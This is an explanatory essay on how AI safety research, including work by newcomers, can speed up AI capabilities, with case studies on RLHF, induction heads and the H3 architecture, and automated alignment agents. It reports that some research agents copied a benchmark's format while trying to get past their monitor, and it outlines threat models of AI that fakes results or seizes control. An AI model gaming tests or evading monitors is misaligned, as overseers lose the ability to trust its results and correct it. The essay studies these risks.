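# How newcomers to AI safety can advance AI capabilities by accident, and how orientation might prevent it

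## What counts as safety work, and when does it advance capabilities?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to make advanced artificial intelligence less likely to cause severe harm. People enter the field from machine learning, physics, mathematics, neuroscience and other disciplines, usually because they want to reduce that risk, but some of their work may increase it. A method that makes an AI system safer can also make it better at reasoning, coding or planning, and so speed up the development of the systems its inventors were worried about. Some critics argue that parts of the field have done more harm than good.

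### Why faster progress might be a cost

Many safety researchers are wary when a technique turns out more useful than they planned, because they think somebody has to find out how to control very capable AI systems, and get the necessary rules in place, before such systems exist. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS (a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors), argued in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the sooner artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match humans across most intellectual work) arrives, the more dangerous it might be, because less time remains for technical research and policy. Going by public forecasts, Kidd took 2033 as a reasonable middle estimate for its arrival and put the chance of seeing it by 2028 at about 20%. On the middle estimate, a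 discovery that brought the date forward by one year would shorten the time left by a seventh.

Others in the field do not accept that faster is worse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to work on risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, discusses two of their arguments. The first is that some safety problems only appear in more capable systems, so somebody has to build those systems before anybody can study the problems. The second is that a well-meaning organisation should race ahead of its less careful competitors. Although Kidd worried about time, he gave examples that support the first argument. Interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs) needed models with coherent concepts, and experiments in which models debate each other needed models that could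 argue. He also thought that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have produced little extra safety research, since the field was then so small. If he is right, an extra year is more useful later, when there are more researchers and better models for them to study.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the argument about study by saying that many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave general progress to the rest of the AI community and use the results when they come. This is a good answer to anyone who proposes to advance capabilities for safety's sake. But if the rest of the community will make that progress anyway, a safety researcher's small accidental contribution may not speed it up much. Most of the disputes that follow depend on how much it does.

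### Safety research, capabilities and the externality between them

Capabilities are what an AI system can do across general tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning, whatever people use it for. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe them in terms of accuracy on typical tasks, sequential decisions in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. The word "typical" matters because the no free lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats the others on average over every possible task, so "general" has to mean general across the tasks that people actually encounter.

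Safety research is research meant to make advanced AI less likely to cause severe harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas and tie each to a piece of a formula from ordinary risk analysis:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

The multiplication sign means only that the terms interact, and readers aren't expected to calculate a number. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model, which lowers exposure. Alignment research addresses hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. Systemic safety research addresses problems in the model's surroundings, such as malicious uses of AI and the poor information people act on, and it can affect all three terms.

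This definition is based on purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter one, which would reserve the term "AI safety" for research goals that measurement can separate from general capability gains. By that standard, work that only makes models smarter is not safety research, whatever its intent. That is a sensible rule for a funder, but the definition based on purpose is better for understanding accidents, because an accident of this kind requires someone whose work had an effect they didn't intend.

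A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with a figure that compares three models on a safety metric and on general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. A researcher who wants a better safety score can produce model B, which beats A on safety and has the same general capabilities, or model C, which beats A on both. A paper that reported only the safety metric would make B and C look like the same kind of success.

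Hendrycks and Mazeika claim that C's effect on overall safety is less clear than B's, not that C is more dangerous than A. A more intelligent model may avoid mistakes that a weaker one would make, but it may also do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. A quick-witted and knowledgeable agent is not necessarily honest or kind.

### Differential progress

Safety metrics also improve when nobody is working on safety. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data before it is adapted to particular tasks, makes models more accurate and has also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent that understands the world better is more capable, and it may also be less likely to cause harm it didn't foresee. So a rising safety score is weak evidence that a safety project achieved anything, unless the score rose more than it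 would have through ordinary progress.

Differential progress is improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying growth in capabilities would have produced by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that across existing models, every ten points of general accuracy come with five points on some safety metric. A new method that adds ten points of accuracy and five of safety follows this trend, so it makes no differential progress. A method that adds ten points of accuracy and twelve of safety makes seven points of differential progress, but its accuracy gain is a capabilities externality. A method that adds seven points of safety and leaves accuracy unchanged makes the same differential progress without the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which the last two methods both do. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid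 externalities altogether, and only the last method does so.

Their real example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it has met before. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, so there is a trend of the kind just described. Some methods nevertheless improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. That is a modest result from one corner of machine learning, but it does establish that the two can come apart. (How to measure an externality in practice is a subject of its own.)

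The idea is older than current AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. He reasoned that people may have little say over whether a technology ever arrives, but some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the principle to single research projects rather than whole technologies.

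Safety work is harder to separate from capabilities work in AI than in some other fields. A society can fund vaccines and restrict work on dangerous pathogens, because different people do the two kinds of work in different places. In AI, safety and capability are often properties of the same model, and the same round of training changes both. Ren and colleagues note that engineers can fairly easily tell an improvement in a computer system's speed from an improvement in its security. In AI, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with general capabilities. This leaves room for safetywashing, which means presenting capabilities progress as safety progress, deliberately or not.

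### Where the two overlap

Truthfulness illustrates the overlap well, since almost everyone would call it a safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into three parts. Accuracy is how often the model's answers are right. Calibration is how well its stated confidence matches its record, so about 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Honesty is whether the model asserts only what it believes.

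Raising accuracy raises capabilities, more or less by definition. A model that answers more questions correctly about chemistry or software is more capable, and a project that pursued truthfulness by raising accuracy would produce something like model C. Improving calibration or honesty need not raise capabilities. If a model gets 60% of a set of questions right but reports 90% confidence each time, training it to report 60% corrects a serious fault without changing how many questions it gets right. Similarly, if a model has worked out the correct answer but gives the user a more welcome one, training it to report the correct answer changes how it uses its knowledge without adding any. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise researchers who care about truthfulness to work on calibration and honesty.

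Safety work need not advance capabilities, but it can do so indirectly. A project may make a model more useful without changing its test scores, which can bring in money and speed up development. For example, a model that can detect its own uncertainty can look something up or ask for help, and customers will pay for a model that does not present guesses as fact. Kidd compared safety work to improving an aeroplane's steering. Once people trust the plane to land where they want, they have a reason to build a faster engine.

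Other areas of research can also advance both safety and capabilities. The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives robustness as the classic case, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very useful. It also lists transparency, meaning direct human access to the goals and properties of a learned system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, is another example. Researchers still dispute whether using it as a safety technique was worth the resulting advance in capabilities.

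### Three claims that people run together

"Safety work advances capabilities" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that a given project has some capabilities externality. Supporting it only requires showing that the work made models more capable, or could. Kidd extends this claim to the whole field when he says that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was not telling anyone to stop doing safety work. He could barely imagine safety research with no effect on capabilities, except in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff.

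A stronger claim is that a project is net negative, meaning that it does more harm than good compared with what would have happened without it. A project can have an externality without being net negative. If it delivers a badly needed safety method two months earlier but brings dangerous systems forward by two weeks, on most views it is still worth doing. If it delivers the method two weeks earlier and brings dangerous systems forward by two months, it probably isn't. The harm also depends on what others would have done. If another group was about to publish the same capabilities advance a week later, the project brought that advance forward by only a week. Kidd hesitated over RLHF partly for this reason. He said that the idea was already in circulation, and he thought that someone else would have developed it.

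Whether bringing newcomers into the field is net negative depends on more than their research results. It depends on what they would otherwise have done, which for a machine learning engineer might well have been capabilities work at higher pay. It also depends on how the harmful projects weigh against the useful ones, and on effects that don't come from research papers. In a 2026 review of careers in field-building (efforts to bring people into safety work and train them), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that some people think the field's impact has been mostly negative so far. Their reasons include that it sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential, and that it slowed political coordination by associating AI safety with liberal politics. The second reason doesn't involve capabilities externalities, so the field could in principle be net negative even if none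 of its projects had any.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-building can steer people into work with a negative impact. It says it has seen several kinds of bad outcomes, but judges them significantly rarer than good ones. That impression carries some weight because its staff meet many people entering the field. However, the organisation does field-building and recommends it as a career, and the review doesn't count the projects that backfired.

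### Who the newcomers are

A newcomer here means someone in their first year or two of safety work, whatever their standing elsewhere. The term includes a physics professor who took up interpretability last spring, but not a 24-year-old who has spent three years at a safety organisation. Many newcomers begin with a university group or a course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact. They can then do research under someone more experienced through a mentored fellowship like MATS. Others use a grant to move part of an existing academic laboratory into safety research, or learn on the job at an AI company or non-profit.

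The field they join is small. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent headcount, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These totals are probably too low, likely because they miss many people who do safety work at organisations not labelled as AI safety organisations. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people whom BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety, and one organisation is unlikely to have reached almost the entire field.

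The number of such people depends on what counts as safety work. The 2020 essay estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and argued that if even a small part of their research overlapped with safety, their total contribution would be comparable to that of the dedicated field. Its author warned readers not to trust the outputs of the essay's model, and a critic replied that alignment probably needs people who are deliberately working on it.

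Newcomers make up a large part of the field, whatever the true total. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. That is more than three times the number of people doing technical safety work in 2025. Not all of them will stay, and some may attend more than one programme, but newcomers will still produce much of the research done in the name of AI safety in 2026.

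## How does safety research end up making AI more capable?

A research result speeds up AI development only if somebody uses it, and different results are useful to different people. A safety researcher may produce a method that makes models more useful, an insight that guides the design of new models, a test that developers can train towards, a demonstration that something is possible, or a fix for a fault that kept a product off the market. One project can produce several of these. RLHF, the best-known case, began as a method and later served as a demonstration and a fix.

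### A method that makes models more useful

The companies that train models are the most likely to reuse a new training method, and doing so gives them a product that customers prefer. RLHF took about seven years to go from an idea to a product that the public noticed.

Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, first wrote about the idea in 2015. He explained his motive in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into problems. People can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could seize control, then act too fast for anyone to correct it. Christiano wanted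 to work on remedies, but those he had in mind also relied on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so he set out to get the basic version working first.

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and that year published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with colleagues there and at DeepMind. In the experiments, an agent played a video game or controlled a simulated robot while a person compared pairs of short clips of its behavior and chose the better one. A separate reward model learned to predict the person's choices. The agent then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, which could give far more feedback than a person had time for. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Christiano had considered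 using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic), persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of its members began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products.

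This led to InstructGPT, which *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which it had trained to continue text, so the model might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI hired people to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. People also ranked different responses to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. In the best-known comparison, people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

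A company that can please its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size saves a lot of money. People preferred the small model because it was better at doing what they asked, though it had no more knowledge than the large one. Christiano relies on this distinction when he says that RLHF doesn't appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and affects them only indirectly, by making AI more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw the distinction less sharply. They point out that developers apply the method to general tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, and that users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy those preferences may become more intelligent. They suggest that safety researchers instead model lasting human values, such as moral considerations or the worth of knowledge and friendship, which have less to do with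 performance on tasks.

### Demonstrations, and fixes that allow deployment

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of.

Competitors learn from a demonstration that an approach works and is worth the effort, even if they don't get the code or the data. They can also show the result to their investors. The 2017 paper had this effect on a small scale, among researchers who had thought human feedback impractical, and ChatGPT later had it on whole companies. In the comments under Christiano's post, one critic blamed ChatGPT for starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that language models had improved a great deal since GPT-3 without the public noticing, and that people would have found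 out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. He attributed ChatGPT's popularity mainly to its conversational design, easy access and a better underlying model.

Some safety researchers deliberately build demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior. Christiano recommends creating small examples of failures that might eventually be catastrophic, such as an agent that behaves well until it can take control of its own reward. One reader objected that the most realistic examples would need some of the same abilities that make future systems dangerous, so building them would directly advance capabilities. The objection is plausible, but the reader gave no example of this happening.

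A fix lets a company release a product it would otherwise have held back. The critic argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control. Shortly after Christiano's post, Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing, internally named Sydney, that was hostile to some users. The critic took this as evidence of what happens without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Even if Sydney lacked the fix, Microsoft still released it.

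### How soon would others have done it?

Christiano's main defence is that safety research contributes only a small part of total capabilities progress. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed things up, and each extra person working on the same problem at the same time adds less. He guessed, with heavy caveats, that his own work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress between 2017 and 2020 by a few tenths of a percent, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

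The critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano then estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems than most AI investment does. If at least half of that is due to RLHF, then on the critic's view RLHF brought artificial general intelligence at least four to eight weeks closer. All of these numbers are guesses, but the two men differ by much less than the tone of their argument suggests.

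They disagreed more about what would have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates good conversations, would have had a very similar effect. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on responses that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano described the difference as real but modest. However, OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic added that average quality was the wrong measure, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst responses.

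Christiano and the critic also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic argued that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set it up on its own, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came partly from OpenAI. This is slightly too strong, because DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Irving, who had led the early work on language models at OpenAI, co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so it isn't good evidence that somebody outside the safety community would have developed the method. Christiano gave the example of John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, saying that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have done this or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had told him that it would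 remove a commercial bottleneck.

Nobody in the exchange said when others would have developed RLHF. The basic method was public from 2017, a rougher substitute was available by 2022, and any company selling a chatbot had good reason to improve on it. A delay of months, or at most a couple of years, seems more likely than a much longer one. Releasing a popular chatbot a year later would not have delayed dangerous AI by a year, because chips and base models would have kept improving in the meantime.

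Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it achieved little for safety, and that if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for its effect on capabilities. Christiano answered that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that one has to weigh the harms of an earlier arrival against the benefits. He thought having RLHF early let researchers test their theories about how it would fail and gave them the foundation for more ambitious methods. He also warned that deliberately leaving AI unhelpful would make people underestimate it, and that progress would be more abrupt when they discovered what it could do.

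That defence depends on safety researchers having made good use of the extra time, and Christiano admits that this went worse than he had hoped. He had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as having models debate each other, to work on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. He also thought that safety researchers' involvement in training language models had a bigger downside than RLHF itself.

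The 2023 estimates predate reasoning models. From 2024, AI companies trained models to reason by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method replaces RLHF's reward model with a checker but keeps much of the same training setup, and OpenAI's RLHF team had built substantial infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning. If that experience helped reasoning models arrive sooner, RLHF advanced capabilities more directly than either side assumed.

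### An insight that guides model design

An interpretability researcher often produces an explanation rather than a method. People who design new model architectures (the arrangements of parts that make up a model) can use that explanation to learn which ability a design is missing.

The clearest example starts with induction heads. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to draw information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from researchers at Anthropic, describes attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat" again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "sat on the mat". The mechanism needs two layers of attention, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context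 Learning* (2025) explains. When token A is followed by token B, the first layer records at B's position that A came just before it. When A appears again, the second layer uses that record to find B and predict it. The 2022 paper argued that induction heads play a major part in the general ability of large models to learn from examples in their prompt.

Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this finding in work on state space models, an alternative to transformers. When a text doubles in length, a transformer's attention needs about four times as much computation, because it compares every token with every other. A state space model keeps a running summary of the text, so its computation only slightly more than doubles, but such models were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task,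 the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to output "2".

The existing state space models did badly on both. The group concluded that the models lacked two abilities, remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across a sequence, and designed a layer called H3 to supply them. One part of the layer keeps track of the most recent tokens, another can hold a token for the rest of the text, and multiplications between their outputs and the input control what enters the memory and what leaves it. In the example, the layer stores the "2" that comes right after "a" and outputs it when "a" appears again.

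The table gives the group's results. The artificial tasks used two-layer models, and the last column comes from 12-layer models with around 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
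| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

For H3, Fu and colleagues took from the induction heads research a task that showed what was wrong with the older designs. They also took a reason to care about the task, citing the earlier paper's argument that abilities of this kind account for most of what transformers learn from their prompts. Most of the rest of H3 came from elsewhere, including the theory of state space models, a simplified form of attention that inspired the layer's structure, and a new algorithm that made it run efficiently on graphics chips. Fu and colleagues even credit associative recall to a different paper.

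The insight cut the pure state space model's perplexity from 24.0 to 21.0, which closed most of the gap with the transformer. But the group's best model was a hybrid that kept two attention layers, and the insight made little difference there. With two attention layers, H3 reached 19.6, while Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, reached 19.8. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from combining the two kinds of layer rather than from H3's specific design. The hybrids kept their advantage at larger sizes, beating transformers of up to 2.7 billion parameters in perplexity and generating text 2.4 times faster.

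Safety researchers who discussed H3 in 2023 mostly doubted that it would affect the strongest models, and some said that no capabilities gain inspired by interpretability had survived being scaled up. But Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, built on its design when he developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023. They tested Mamba on an induction heads task, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability is therefore a documented influence on an architecture that companies use. How much sooner the architecture arrived as a result is harder to judge, because the H3 group was already trying to improve state space models, and it would have been natural to check their memory even if nobody had discovered induction heads.

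Some critics argue more broadly that anyone can use an interpretability finding for safety or for capabilities, and that most of the benefit will go to capabilities because far more people work on them. But developers who already have many ways to improve their models may gain little from one more, while a finding may help more with a hard safety problem that has no solution yet. The critics' argument is strongest for research that tries to understand a whole architecture, because a finding about how a model remembers is useful to anyone designing another model. A finding about how a model represents its goals has fewer uses outside safety.

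### Interpretability inside the training process

Researchers designed H3 after reading an interpretability paper. Researchers now also use interpretability tools during training itself. *Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports finding patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding such a pattern artificially during training made the model less likely to acquire the trait from its training data, because the model no longer had to shift in that direction to fit the data.

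*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes another case, in which AI agents looked for training methods that correct faults in small language models. To reduce sycophancy, the agents generated non-sycophantic answers using activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, and then trained the model on those answers. According to Anthropic, where much of the work took place, steering produced cleaner examples than prompting did. To make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to an internal direction that controls whether the model refuses.

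Both projects produced the safer behaviour the researchers wanted, but nothing in the techniques limits them to safety. If a developer could find an internal pattern that corresponds to careful reasoning, the same steps might produce better training examples for reasoning. This is a conjecture, and neither project tried it.

### A test that becomes a training target

When a researcher publishes a safety test, product teams and capabilities researchers can use it to get quick feedback on something that was previously hard to measure, and work to improve their models' scores. This matters most when the test measures a skill. Testing whether a model can hack into a computer or work for days without supervision might reveal a danger, but some customers would also pay for a model that does well on the test.

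No solid case here shows a developer using a safety evaluation to build a more capable model, so the case for this route rests on argument. The closest example is associative recall, a laboratory task that was never a safety evaluation. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes it as a popular way to assess promising architectures that takes relatively few resources. It credits the induction heads paper with introducing the task, but this is doubtful because the H3 paper cites another source. The example still shows that a small test that became popular partly through interpretability research can guide capabilities work for years.

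The first half of the route, in which developers optimise a model directly against safety tests, certainly works. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, and gave their agents three to five public benchmarks for each. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

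If training raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares they closed on each benchmark. This mean falls to zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, so they couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvements didn't generalise.

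The project also shows how publishing a test encourages imitation. In ten of the 1,601 attempts, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the program monitoring the agent. A developer under pressure to report good scores would also be tempted to copy the format.

### Research agents as dual-use tools

The agents may prove more useful to others than anything they discovered. Chen and colleagues, who first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built a harness, the software that organises the agents' work. Four agents survey the literature. Five others, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposes a method and writes it up, waits for a monitor to approve the code, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip,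 and receives a score. It can also read the other agents' results and build on their code.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for the human proposals. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so many failed attempts are affordable.

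The harness is public, and little in the loop is specific to safety. Someone could replace the sycophancy benchmarks with mathematics problems and have the agents search for methods that raise the score. This might even be easier than searching for safety methods. Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. It is easy to check whether a model has solved an equation, but some kinds of misbehaviour may only appear after days of independent work.

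Their safeguards don't prevent this use. The harness rejects a method if it clearly lowers the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but has no rule against raising it. A method that improved both safety and mathematics would pass, so the harness would accept model C from Hendrycks and Mazeika's figure as readily as model B. This suits a company that wants safe and useful models, but it doesn't limit capabilities externalities.

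A related project could also serve both safety and capabilities. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more intelligent than themselves. But a company short of expert labels has the same problem and would also benefit from a solution.

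All the experiments that Chen and colleagues describe were aimed at misbehaviour, so the claim that the harness would work equally well for capabilities is still an inference. Half an hour of training may be enough to change how a small model behaves but not to teach it much. Most of the agents' methods trained a model on its own outputs, which suggests that they were often bringing out abilities the model already had. Improving its reasoning might take larger experiments, which fewer developers could afford.

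The big AI companies may not gain much from the harness. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. If companies already have agents that improve capabilities, publishing a version for safety research adds little to what they can do and may help safety catch up. Smaller developers without such agents stand to gain more.

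The agents' fixes are perhaps a more likely way for this research to speed up deployment. One of the ten problems was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or document. A company has to deal with this before it can sell an agent that reads email and makes purchases. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. They closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents needed about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems, so this doesn't mean that a company could skip the rest of its alignment training. But if methods that need so little time and data prove reliable, companies will spend less time and money getting each new model ready for release.

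### The people behind these cases

Most of the people in these cases were not newcomers. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 before joining OpenAI (Filan, 2021), but by then he had been writing about learning from human feedback for two years. He worked with senior researchers and had considered and rejected the objections to his work. The induction heads researchers worked at one of the leading AI companies. The H3 group, which turned their finding into a better architecture, consisted of specialists in model design who weren't presenting their work as safety research.

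Chen's project comes closest to a newcomer's work, because Chen did it in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a safety research fellowship. But Chen's two coauthors included an Anthropic researcher, and the company supplied the models. All these projects had good ideas and skilled engineers, and most had a great deal of computing power. Without these, they would probably have had much less effect on capabilities. A newcomer with a small budget can take any of the same five routes, but is less likely to advance capabilities as much.

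## Why might newcomers, and researchers from other fields, be more prone to this?

Even if newcomers seldom advance capabilities by much, they may be more likely than experienced researchers to choose projects that help capabilities more than safety. Nobody has measured whether they are. The proposed causes rest on argument and on experience of how research works in other fields, and several apply as much to established professors as to people in their first year.

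### Habits from another field

Researchers learn what a good result looks like in their first field and keep looking for it in the next one. A machine learning engineer usually treats a higher accuracy score or a cheaper training run as progress. An engineer who moves into safety and still judges results this way will see the most promise in projects that make models better or cheaper. The mistake is hard for the engineer to notice because the work is going well by every standard they trust.

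Physicists and mathematicians tend to value simple explanations that cover many cases. This draws them towards accounts of how a whole class of models learns. Of all interpretability results, these are the most likely to help people design new models, as when work on induction heads informed the design of the H3 architecture.

Academics also learn to choose problems that they can solve and publish on. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post by a doctoral student, predicted that public interest in AI risk would bring many academics into the field. One commenter, who admitted that their opinions were cynical and based on little data, replied that serious AI venues rarely publish a paper unless it shows that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon. It is hard to do either when studying dangers from systems that don't exist yet.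 Doctoral students and their supervisors need publications, so they choose nearer-term problems.

Another commenter expected most academic safety research to focus on tractable problems rather than important or neglected ones, and to speed up capabilities by accident. The commenter didn't explain the connection, but a plausible one is that problems in machine learning are often tractable because somebody has already built a test for them and results come back quickly, which is more often true of capabilities than of safety. Reviewers may make the bias worse. If two methods improve safety equally and the second also raises accuracy, the paper on the second looks better, although that method is model C in Hendrycks and Mazeika's figure and the first is model B.

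Safety researchers disagree about how much these incentives matter. In *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), PabloAMC argued that the field needed more peer-reviewed papers because writing them forces people to find concrete solutions to concrete problems. Simon Skade replied that academics would work on whatever they could do with current systems, and would pick subproblems that can be solved quickly instead of trying to understand the central difficulties. PabloAMC agreed that some of this would happen, but thought the field would still be better off than it was then, when it could hardly measure its progress. Skade's objection is mostly that such work would be useless, which wastes money and talent but doesn't bring dangerous systems any closer. His argument therefore supports only part of the case that academics are likely to do harm.

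### What newcomers don't yet know

Many newcomers start without a threat model, an explicit account of how an AI system could come to cause severe harm. In one such account, a company trains an agent on tasks where people check only the final result, the agent learns to fake results, and people later trust it with work that nobody can check. A researcher who has this account in mind can ask which of these steps a project would prevent. Without a threat model, someone who just feels that AI should be more reliable can count almost any improvement as safety, including better memory or fewer bugs in the code a model writes.

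People without a threat model of their own may assume that somebody has already checked whether a project helps if a safety fund pays for it or a well-known safety researcher supervises it. In the discussion under PabloAMC's post, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence, the university would happily take the money, let its professors carry on with their existing work and mention safety in its press releases. He was less worried about grants for a particular project, because the funder can judge the project on its merits. A student who joins the endowed professor's group can't easily tell what the group would have worked on without the money. A supervisor's sincere concern for safety doesn't guarantee that a project helps either, as the dispute over RLHF shows.

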